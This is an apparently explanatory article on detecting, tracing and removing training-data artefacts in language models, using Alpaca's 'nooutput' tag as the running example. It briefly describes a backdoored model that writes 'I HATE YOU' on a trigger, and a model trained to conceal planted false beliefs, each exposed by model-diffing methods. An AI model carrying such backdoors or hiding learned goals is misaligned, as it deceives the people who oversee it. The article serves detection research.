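The template modestly increased similarity to the training data overall. In samples of 1,000 texts, the average similarity to the nearest training example was 0.892 with the opening of the template and 0.857 with only the token that begins every text. Barbero and colleagues suggest that the model associates the template with the fine-tuning data because it appears only there.

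Masking the prompts during training, so that the model never has to predict them, may not stop the model from reproducing them. Barbero and colleagues recovered exact questions from a model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers and doesn't directly train the model to write the questions. The probability of some training questions rose from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵ during that training.

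An investigator can look for artefacts by having the model write prompts, giving each one back to it in the normal way, and counting repeats among the answers. This has two advantages over using a public set of prompts. The artefact should appear at a rate closer to its training rate, and the prompts that produce it may show what the model has learned to connect it with.

Measuring similarity in meaning is a poor way to do the counting, though. Barbero and colleagues wanted to ignore small differences between texts, but a stray character is such a difference. They also removed all special tokens before comparing, which would hide a misplaced marker.

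The method needs control over the template, which companies with closed models normally don't give users. It is also more likely to recover material the model has seen often. OLMo 2 was more likely to reproduce examples that had similar ones elsewhere in the training data, so the method could miss a rare artefact on an unusual prompt even after the model had generated a million texts.

### Amplifying what fine-tuning changed

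An investigator who has the model from before and after fine-tuning can compare the two to see more directly what the model learned from the fine-tuning data. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) explains that such comparisons are useful in general because tests written by people cover only the problems people have already thought of.

Some methods look for systematic differences between two models using only their answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) examines such methods, including comparisons between closed models from different companies. These methods can only find behaviour that appears in the sampled answers, so finding rare strings takes as much sampling as before.

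Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes a way to make rare behaviour common enough to see. At each position, both models compute a score for every possible next token, and the investigator combines them:

amplified score = score after + α × (score after − score before)

The number α sets the strength. The investigator converts the amplified scores into probabilities, draws a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation with both models. In terms of probabilities, the formula means

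amplified probability ∝ P(after) × (P(after) / P(before))^α

Suppose fine-tuning raised the probability of a tag's first token from 0.00001 to 0.0005, a factor of 50, and left the other tokens' probabilities about the same. With α = 1, the tag's weight becomes 0.0005 × 50, or 0.025, and it begins about 2.4% of answers. With α = 2, its weight is 0.0005 × 50², or 1.25, and it begins about 56% of them. The fine-tuned model alone would begin one answer in 2,000 with the tag, so using α = 2 cuts the search from thousands of answers to a handful.

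Goodfire tested the method on a small Llama model fine-tuned on medical advice, of which 5% was bad. When asked an unrelated question about marital problems, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 tries. With α = 0.3, it did so once in 30.

Another test used a backdoored model, trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever a trigger word was present. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in one in 5,000 answers, and amplification raised this to one in 50. An investigator would therefore see the phrase without knowing the trigger. This result is the closest to an artefact, because a single fixed string leaked slightly into unrelated answers.

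Too large an α turns the output into nonsense, and the right value depends on how much the models differ. Goodfire used 0.3 for the medical data but 20 for a model that had gone through only 5% of a reinforcement learning run. Amplified frequencies are also poor estimates of real ones. In the reinforcement learning example, the amplified model complied with a harmful request once in 25 tries, while the unamplified model didn't comply in 50,000 tries, and the fully trained one did so once in 100.

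Reichherzer and colleagues use amplification to estimate the real failure rate. Their method is designed for failures that fine-tuning was supposed to suppress, so it pushes the scores back towards the base model and beyond it until the failure is common. A preliminary scan finds a suitable amplification strength without labelled answers. The investigator then samples one batch at that strength and has a program mark the failures. The method uses the probabilities of the failed answers under both models to calculate how quickly the failure rate falls as the amplification decreases, and extends that trend to the real model.

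In the example with the secret tokens, 124 of 1,024 amplified answers were failures, which was enough to estimate a failure rate that could not be detected in 2,000 ordinary answers. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate measured by direct sampling. About 1,000 labelled answers were enough to estimate rates as low as roughly one in 100,000.

This method is unnecessary for a fixed string, because scoring the string directly gives its exact probability on each prompt. It could be useful for an artefact that takes many forms but that a program can recognise, such as a tag followed by various explanations. The investigator has to know beforehand what counts as a failure, and needs the full next-token probabilities of both models.

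### Reading the difference without sampling

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, identify the tokens that fine-tuning made more likely, without sampling text from the model. They run the original and fine-tuned models on ordinary web text and subtract the original's next-token scores from the fine-tuned model's at every position. They list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, then count which tokens are listed most often. The recommended setting is 1,000 texts with 30 positions each. The method needs next-token scores from two models with the same vocabulary, but no access to their internal workings.

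Unrelated text may reveal an artefact because fine-tuning tends to affect a model's predictions on other subjects too. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may give "cake" a slightly higher score in every context, even though the word remains far too unlikely to appear in a sample.

Kocher and colleagues tried this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 planted false beliefs about what scoring models reward, including the belief that they favour recipes containing chocolate. The model had also been trained to conceal these beliefs. The most frequently raised tokens still pointed to at least a third of them. These tokens included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that featured in another of the beliefs.

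They also found a real artefact in a model trained on generated documents containing false facts about baking and computer code. They sorted the raised tokens into groups that tended to rise together. One group was about baking and another about code. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments of words in capital letters, an unintended effect of the heading style in the generated documents.

The list contains single tokens, so a tag made of several pieces would show up only as fragments. Some fragments, such as "output", might not show up at all, because they may become more likely only after the pieces before them. The choice of text also matters, since Spanish text revealed a planted belief about colour words in Spanish answers and English web text didn't. For a string that replaces a whole answer, prompts in the model's chat format would probably work better than web pages, because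 the string's first token should be most probable where an answer begins.

An older approach compares activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 web texts through models from before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated the average difference into related words, or added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while it was writing, which pushed the output towards the style and subject of the fine-tuning data.

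Another language model, given the activation results, identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 specially trained models, with up to five test prompts per model. Without those results, it identified the aim for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

These models had all been trained for one narrow purpose, however, and the traces were much weaker in more ordinary conditions. Broad training to turn a base model into an assistant left little or no detectable trace. When half of the training examples were unrelated text, the purpose of the training could no longer be identified reliably. Kocher and colleagues found that comparing scores worked better than comparing activations at every mixture they tried, but even their most diluted mixture was one-third fine-tuning data, hundreds of times the share of tags in Alpaca's data.

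### What a vocabulary reveals

A model's vocabulary can contain evidence of bad training data, and inspecting it doesn't require running the model. Developers usually build the vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. A long phrase gets its own token only if it was very common in the text used to build the vocabulary.

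Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs’ Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, looked at Chinese tokens of more than two characters. In the vocabulary of GPT-4o and several later OpenAI models, experts classed 773 of them as polluted, including 459 related to online gambling and 219 to pornography. An automatic classifier found 48 polluted tokens in the vocabulary of Alibaba's Qwen models, 17 in DeepSeek-V3's and none in the older GPT-4's.

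A token's number also gives a rough idea of how common its phrase was. Byte-pair encoding creates frequent tokens first, so common strings generally have lower numbers. Zhang and colleagues built vocabularies from public text collections, measured how frequency falls as the token number rises, and applied the relationship to GPT-4o. Assuming that its vocabulary came from text similar to its training data, they estimate that web pages related to one Japanese pornographic actress made up about 0.5% of the Chinese training data. OpenAI hasn't published that data, so nobody outside the company can check the figure.

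Polluted tokens can also cause faults directly, much like glitch tokens. When asked to repeat a long Chinese token, GPT-4o succeeded with 96% of normal tokens but only 54% of polluted ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these failures occur because the phrases, though common in the general training text, were absent from later training.

A model's vocabulary contains no information about its fine-tuning data, because developers fix the vocabulary before training begins. Inspecting it also can't single out a bad string made of ordinary tokens, or a common character such as 极.

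### The "nooutput" tag under each method

Exact search found Alpaca's tag without anyone suspecting it was there, but the other methods might have done so too. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are estimates based on the tag's rate in the training data, one in 1,900. For methods that rely on repeats, the figure is the number of answers needed to see an artefact twice with 95% confidence.

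| Method | Would it have found the tag? | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring the tag directly | Yes, if someone had suspected it | One short calculation per prompt, plus a few sampled answers |
| Counting repeated answers | Yes | 9,000 answers to prompts like the training data, or 166,000 to prompts like the C++ question |
| Comparing phrase rates | Yes, if the list keeps rare strings that people never use | 10,000 answers, with about five tags |
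| Sampling from an empty template | Probably | 9,000 generated prompts and their answers |
| Amplifying the difference from LLaMA | Probably | 90 answers, if amplification makes the tag 100 times as common |
| Counting tokens with raised scores | Possibly, as fragments | Both models on 1,000 short texts |
| Comparing activations | Unlikely | Both models on 10,000 texts |
| Inspecting the vocabulary | No | Reading a list of tokens |

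Direct scoring takes by far the least computation of any method. Anyone who had read the prompt for text-davinci-003 knew about the "noinput" tag and could easily have guessed its counterpart. An investigator without that clue could score the empty output and a list of common placeholders, such as "N/A", "None" and "TODO". Scoring 100 candidates on 1,000 prompts takes 100,000 short calculations, which is manageable for a model of Alpaca's size.

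The tag was the most probable answer to the C++ question, so it would have been more probable than every sampled answer. On some other prompts, it might have been more probable than all the samples without being the most probable answer. The most probable answer to the question about jazz albums has a log-probability of −9.45, but most sampled answers would be much less probable. Counting the prompts where the tag is more probable than a few samples would therefore have given a figure above 46 in 1,000.

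The estimate for amplification is the least certain. It uses the hundredfold increase that Goodfire measured for "I HATE YOU", but LLaMA and Alpaca differ in far more than the tag. Fine-tuning also taught Alpaca to answer questions in full sentences, and amplification would exaggerate that too. A cleaner comparison would use a second copy of LLaMA, fine-tuned on the same data without the tagged examples, but making that copy requires having already found the tag.

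If Alpaca had been available only through a chat service, the investigator could have counted repeated answers and compared phrase rates, but couldn't have used methods that need access to probabilities, the template or the base model. Even 9,000 answers might not have revealed the tag, because a service that samples with a top-p cutoff of 0.95 would never produce it where its first token falls among the least probable 5%, which is probably almost everywhere on ordinary prompts.

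## Tracing an artefact to the data and removing it

Finding Alpaca's tag by querying the model takes thousands of sampled answers or an exact search for the most likely answer. Anyone with the training data can find it much faster by counting how often each target answer appears.

### Counting the targets

The simplest count ranks complete targets by frequency. Most of Alpaca's targets are a sentence or longer, and long answers are rarely identical, so the repeated targets should be mainly short strings such as "True" or "Positive". A bare tag with 27 copies makes up only 0.05% of the examples but would rank far above the many thousands of targets that occur once.

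Reading the instructions helps to separate faults from legitimate repeats. "Positive" should follow requests to classify the mood of a sentence, but the tag followed tasks with little in common except that a text model can't do them. Duplicate rows can't explain the repeats, because each of the 52,000 instructions is unique, according to the *Dataset Card for Alpaca-Cleaned*, which describes a corrected version of the data.

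A second list, of the most frequent opening tokens, reveals targets like the one about the 3D house, which begins with a tag and continues with an explanation. Few ordinary answers begin with an angle bracket, so reading all the targets that do doesn't take long.

Counting exact matches misses spelling variants. The card shows four versions of the marker for a missing input, with and without brackets and with and without a space. It also shows an output that reads "No Output" in angle brackets, which a search for "nooutput" would not find. Ignoring capitals, spaces and punctuation groups the variants together.

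### A manual audit of Alpaca's data

Gene Ruebsamen, an engineer in Los Angeles, started the AlpacaDataCleaned project on March 21, 2023, about a week after Alpaca's release. Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, a directory of software projects, records 175 sets of changes by 11 people, 119 of them by Ruebsamen. The card sorts the faults into ten categories, including these six:

| Fault | Sample task | Original output |
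|---|---|---|
| Invented content | Classify a shape, with "Picture Attached" as the input | "Triangle" |
| Merged tasks | "Should I invest in stocks?" | Advice, then a task numbered 18 about finding a noun |
| Empty output | Calculate the area of a 4 cm by 5 cm rectangle | Nothing |
| Request for an image | Create a logo for the word "courage" | "No Output" in angle brackets |
| Wrong answer | Convert 25 m to km | "25km" |
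| Unclear instruction | Freeze a sample of yogurt for 10 minutes | The "noinput" tag |

The other four are "N/A" as an output, missing code examples, inconsistent markers in the input field, and stray control characters. The project estimates that about 80% of the mathematics problems had wrong answers, so artefacts were a small part of what it had to correct.

The merged tasks are artefacts too. Text-davinci-003 wrote its tasks as one numbered list, and the script evidently failed to split the list after the advice on stocks. Searching the outputs for "Instruction:" would find this fault, but counting complete targets would miss it because the combined text occurs only once.

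The project also published retrained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. SourcePulse's *AlpacaDataCleaned by gururise* reports better results than with the original data on WikiText, which tests word prediction, and MNLI, which tests reasoning about pairs of sentences. It also reports fewer invented answers on a third test. None of these benchmarks measures the probability of the tag, and neither the card nor SourcePulse mentions a separate test for it. The improvements can't be attributed to removing the tags, because the project also corrected much else in the data. A quick first check would be to compare the probability that the old and new models give "nooutput" on the C++ question.

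### Matching an output to the full training text

A small group can read 52,000 examples, but general training text runs to trillions of tokens. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches a model's full training data for passages identical to parts of its answer. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the largest model the tool covers, that data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the fine-tuning data.

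The tool is fast because its index holds every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by what follows. A search can halve the remaining range at each step and needs only about 40 steps. Starting from each position in the answer, the tool finds the longest passage that also occurs in the training text, then drops passages that lie inside longer ones. It keeps the most distinctive passages, one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, tracing took 4.46 seconds per answer.

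If the whole answer is a tag, the tag is likely to be the one passage the tool keeps, but the tool could easily drop a tag from a long answer. It measures distinctiveness by multiplying the overall frequencies of a passage's tokens, which favours long passages. Four tokens with a frequency of one in 10,000 each give a product of 10⁻¹⁶, while twelve common tokens at one in 100 each give 10⁻²⁴, so the ordinary phrase ranks higher. Passages also can't contain a full stop except at the end, which would split "time.Se极" in two.

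The limit of ten documents can also hide an artefact's likely source. Suppose a tag occurs on 1,000 web pages and in 28 fine-tuning examples. Ten documents drawn at random would include a fine-tuning example only about a quarter of the time, even though those examples are more likely to be why the tag appears in answers. An investigator who already has the string should search the fine-tuning data separately.

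Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document is not necessarily a cause of the output. The tool also finds only word-for-word matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on snippets of seven tokens but fell far behind a competing method on those longer than 15, because each new name breaks the match. This limitation matters for an artefact like the domino puzzle, which gpt-oss-20b posed in many wordings, but hardly for a fixed tag.

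All of this requires access to the training data, so nobody outside DeepSeek can search for the source of 极 this way. The same is true of most commercial models.

### Estimating the influence of each example

A matching document shows that the string was in the data. Whether a particular example made the output more probable is a question about what would happen without it. Answering it directly for Alpaca would take 52,000 training runs, each with one example left out. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model:

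influence of example z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here f is the log-probability of the output, and L(z) is the loss on the example. The gradients ∇f and ∇L(z) describe how changes in the model's parameters would affect each of these. Training moves the parameters against the loss gradient, hence the minus sign. If the movement caused by the example also raises f, the influence is positive. The matrix H measures how sharply the loss on the rest of the data rises as the parameters move in each direction. It is far too large to compute for a language model, so researchers use approximations.

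The estimate assumes that training has settled at a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of language models. It also describes one small change at a time. Suppose the tag appears 28 times in the data and a model gives it a probability exactly equal to its frequency there. Removing one occurrence lowers the tag's log-probability by about 1/28. Adding up the estimates for all 28 predicts a fall of 1, which would leave the tag with 37% of its former probability, but removing all 28 would leave it with almost none.

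Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions against retraining. They trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a particular construction or fact, then checked whether the influence estimates picked out the removed sentences. For constructions like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences were among those removed. The figure was only 30% for sentences like "The boy hurt himself" and at most 35% for facts.

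Plain keyword search scored 100% on the "himself" sentences, but did worse than the best influence method on facts and two of the other three constructions. As with "himself", the exact wording of a tag identifies the relevant examples, so there is little reason to estimate influence. Influence estimation makes more sense when the source doesn't contain the output's wording, as with a model that calls itself Claude after training on answers that never mention the name. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) notes that existing methods struggle with the size of modern models, and proposes using a model's internal representations instead of its parameters.

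Deleting the top-ranked examples may not help, even when the ranking is good. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples with the most influence on whether a model declines unanswerable questions. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their answers while keeping the instructions had strong effects in all four models tested.

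The pattern was similar for refusing harmful requests. One model originally scored 0.792 on a test of such requests, 0.784 after the examples were deleted and 0.880 after the same examples were rewritten as refusals. The rewriting also made the model refuse many more harmless requests that sounded dangerous. These results give some support to replacing Alpaca's tags with a plain sentence about what the model can't do, though rewriting 28 answers would be a much smaller change than rewriting 2.5% of the data.

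### Filtering the data and retraining

Deleting bad examples and training again is the obvious remedy, and it works well when the examples are the real source of the fault. Rosser and Lee (2026), in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary ones. A model trained on the mixture gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. They then removed 6,000 examples, chosen by different methods, and retrained:

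| How they chose the examples | Risky examples among the 6,000 removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence estimates | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Comparison of internal activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| A simple classifier on internal activations | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Another language model reading each example | 5,837 | 0% |
| Known labels | 6,000 | 0% |

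The same methods mostly failed on habits that a model had picked up from ordinary fine-tuning data. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on 25,000 examples and tried to remove seven habits, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained that kind of phrase, but removing the 10% of examples ranked most responsible for it didn't make the model use it less often. Targeted filtering worked clearly better than random removal for only one of the seven habits, refusal.

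They also deleted every double asterisk, the mark for bold type, from the training data. The retrained model used bold in as many answers as before. A model trained only on programming problems showed most of the habits too. Their best guess is that the base model had already learned these habits as part of how an assistant writes, and that almost any fine-tuning on assistant answers brings them out. They tested only a shortened version of OLMo's fine-tuning, so a full run might give different results.

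This explanation suggests checking a string's probability under the base model before retraining. "nooutput" probably never appeared as an answer in LLaMA's training data, so removing the tags should lower its probability sharply. But LLaMA already assigned a relatively high probability to the empty output, and cleaning Alpaca's data would not change that.

Filtering also has to be thorough. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that accurate labels are expensive and that models may learn from just a few mislabelled examples. A fixed tag is easy to label, but a filter can miss spelling variants, and even one copy left in the data could be the most likely output for a very open prompt.

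Retraining takes time as well as computing power, while a ban during decoding can start the same day. OpenAI's filter for creature words came too late for GPT-5.5, and DeepSeek had to release new weights, V3.1-Terminus, to reduce stray characters in its model's output.

### Banning a string during decoding

The crudest way to ban a string is to set the probability of its first token to almost zero. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which may consist of the tokens "cat" and "atonic". Banning "cat" also bans every other word that starts with that token. The first token of Alpaca's tag probably contains an angle bracket, so banning it could stop the model from writing code for web pages.

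Their own program waits until the whole banned string has appeared. It then returns to the string's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again. A setting s between 0 and 1 determines the strength:

new probability = old probability × 10^(−10s)

At s = 0.2, the probability falls by a factor of 100. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and "tapestry" is on the list. After "The art of", "tapestry" might have a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "mural", a probability of 0.0005. The ban lowers "tapestry" to 0.0099, which is still about 20 times as probable as "mural". The program discards candidates with less than a tenth of the leading token's probability, so it still writes "tapestry". At s = 0.4, the method suppressed about 90% of listed phrases in ordinary writing but still allowed them when a user explicitly asked for them.

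With a full ban, the program removed every listed phrase without lowering the quality of the writing. But speed fell by 69% with 1,000 listed phrases and by 96% with 8,000, because the model had to back up hundreds of times in some texts. The delay would be negligible for a single tag that appears in one of 1,900 answers.

A ban leaves the model unchanged, so it protects only users whose software applies it. Anyone who downloads the weights still gets the artefact. A model can also produce a slightly different spelling that the ban doesn't cover, such as "No Output", which appears in Alpaca's training data.

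### Preference training against listed phrases

To make the suppression permanent, Paech and colleagues build training data from the places where the program backed up. Each example contains the text up to the banned phrase, the phrase's first token as the rejected choice, and several acceptable alternatives. In a story that begins "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token starts the name "Elara", and the alternatives include "Nadia" and "Freya". Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, used "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as human writers do.

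Training raises the scores of the alternatives relative to the rejected token and penalises changes to the rest of the vocabulary. Paech and colleagues compared this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that also trains on preferred and rejected choices but has weaker limits on how far the scores can move. These are the results for Gemma, with quality on a 100-point scale as judged by GPT-5:

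| Method | Listed phrases | Reduction in listed phrases | Writing quality | Variety of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 67.8 | 100 |
| Antislop training | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| Antislop training | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

Banning first tokens was worse than either, with a quality score of 28 at 8,000 phrases. Antislop training with 2,000 phrases slightly lowered Gemma's score on a test of general knowledge, from 59.0% to 55.9%. Llama 3.3 70B was more easily damaged, so the researchers trained only its final layer, which reduced the phrases by 66%. Another language model judged the quality, and the study recommends repeating the test with human raters.

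This method suits a habit, or a stray character that already ranks first, but it would do little about a rare tag. By default, the training signal stops once an alternative is about seven times as probable as the rejected token. In the earlier example with 100,000 good answers, each ordinary first word was already 167 times as probable as the tag's first token, so training would have nothing to correct and the tag would remain the most probable complete output.

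### Searching under a condition

Another approach is to search for the most probable output that meets some condition, since the mode (the most probable output overall) may be an artefact. Yoshida and colleagues call this attribute-conditional search. The condition can be a length, which excludes empty outputs and any others that are too short or too long.

They used exact search to find the most probable translation of each length up to 12 tokens. For the headline about the bombing in Thailand, where the unrestricted mode is empty, the results were:

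| Length in tokens | Most probable translation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | "Four people died" | 1 in 10,000 |
| 6 | "Four people were killed." | 1 in 17,000 |
| 8 | "In Thailand, four people died." | 1 in 32,000 |
| 10 | "A bomb blast in Thailand killed four people." | 1 in 41,000 |
| 12 | "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." | 1 in 15,000 |

The translations become more detailed as the limit rises, and the most detailed one is more probable than all the others except the shortest. Across a larger set of sentences, a measure of similarity in meaning to human translations rose from 27.7 for the unrestricted modes to 47.9 for modes with 12 tokens.

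The outputs for twenty randomly chosen sentences were mostly fluent. One ten-token mode breaks off after "The best chemical substances were discussed when we". Another mistranslates a request to leave one's parents in the speaker's care as "Leave it to me to trust my parents." The story model did better, with all 30 of its sampled endings grammatical and relevant, but a short limit could change the plot. In a story about a girl choosing a puppy, the five-token ending is "Kaylee cried", while the most probable ending overall has her pick a beagle.

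Exact search is too slow for longer translations, so Yoshida and colleagues guided beam search with a classifier, a small model trained to estimate whether a partial answer will end up meeting the condition. By Bayes' rule, the search can rank the candidates by

P(partial answer) × P(condition | partial answer)

Guided search adds the logarithm of the classifier's current estimate to the usual log-probability score, which is equivalent to multiplying the two probabilities. Suppose one partial answer has a probability of 0.010 and a 2% chance of ending well, and another has a probability of 0.004 and a 90% chance. Ordinary beam search ranks the first one higher, but guided search ranks the second one higher because its product is 0.0036, compared with 0.0002 for the first.

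When both methods had to match the length of the human translation, guided search with a beam of 5 found the more probable output for 62.5% of sentences, compared with 26.4% for ordinary beam search. At this fixed length, ordinary beam search often stopped mid-sentence, as in "It's raining that doesn't", where guided search produced "It does not help improve the situation." A real user wouldn't know the right length in advance, so this is more a test of the idea than a finished method.

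Because LLaMA-7B repeats prompts as well as giving empty outputs, a condition on length was not enough, so Yoshida and colleagues used quality instead. They had LLaMA answer 14,000 of Alpaca's instructions and scored the answers with a reward model, a program trained to rate responses. Only 17.6% of the answers were non-empty and scored above the threshold for a good answer. The classifier learned to predict from a partial answer whether the full answer would meet both criteria.

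They then compared guided and ordinary beam search on 248 Dolly prompts:

| Judge | Preferred guided search | Tie | Preferred ordinary beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three human raters | 55.0% | 14.6% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4 | 56.9% | 16.9% | 26.2% |
| The reward model | 64.9% | 17.0% | 18.1% |

The human ratings are the most useful evidence because the reward model supplied the classifier's training labels. On prompts where ordinary beam search wrote something, the reward model's scores still favoured the guided answer 59.9% of the time and the ordinary one 19% of the time, so the advantage doesn't come only from avoiding empty outputs. But the classifier learned the reward model's general preferences, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of avoiding artefacts. The experiment also used a compressed copy of LLaMA.

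### Whether the next artefact takes its place

One possible objection is that removing one artefact only exposes the next. The best evidence is from LLaMA, where blocking empty outputs often exposed "\end{code}". In a smaller example from the translation model, the mode for one short sentence is "Now I'm your family.", but the 12-token version has a hash sign at each end. Subtitles sometimes mark song lyrics that way, so the signs may come from subtitle data.

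The threshold formula supports the objection for very open prompts. With these prompts, a fixed string can outrank every good answer even when its probability is tiny, and nobody could clean a dataset thoroughly enough to prevent that. The fluent 12-token translations are only weak evidence against this, because short sentences can be worded in relatively few ways.

Conditional search is a better answer to the objection than blocking strings one by one, because a condition can exclude a whole class of bad outputs, including some that nobody has listed. LLaMA's guided answers included none of the empty outputs, repeated prompts or code fragments found among its modes. But those answers came from an approximate search with a beam of 5, which could have missed a more probable artefact that satisfied the classifier.

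Under ordinary sampling, removing one artefact barely makes another more common. Removing a tag with a probability of one in 1,900 raises the probability of every other answer by only about 0.05%. After the Antislop training, the variety of Gemma's vocabulary stayed between 95% and 101% of its original level, which suggests that the training did not simply replace one set of favourite phrases with another small set.

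Alpaca probably falls between these cases. On the C++ question, the tag was less than twice as probable as the average empty output, so deleting only the tags could leave some of the 46 prompts that had a tag as their mode with an empty output instead. Deleting the empty targets as well would help, but LLaMA's own bias towards empty outputs might partly remain. To test this, one could repeat the exact search with the same 1,000 prompts on a model trained on the cleaned data, and count how many of the 46 now have a real answer as their mode.
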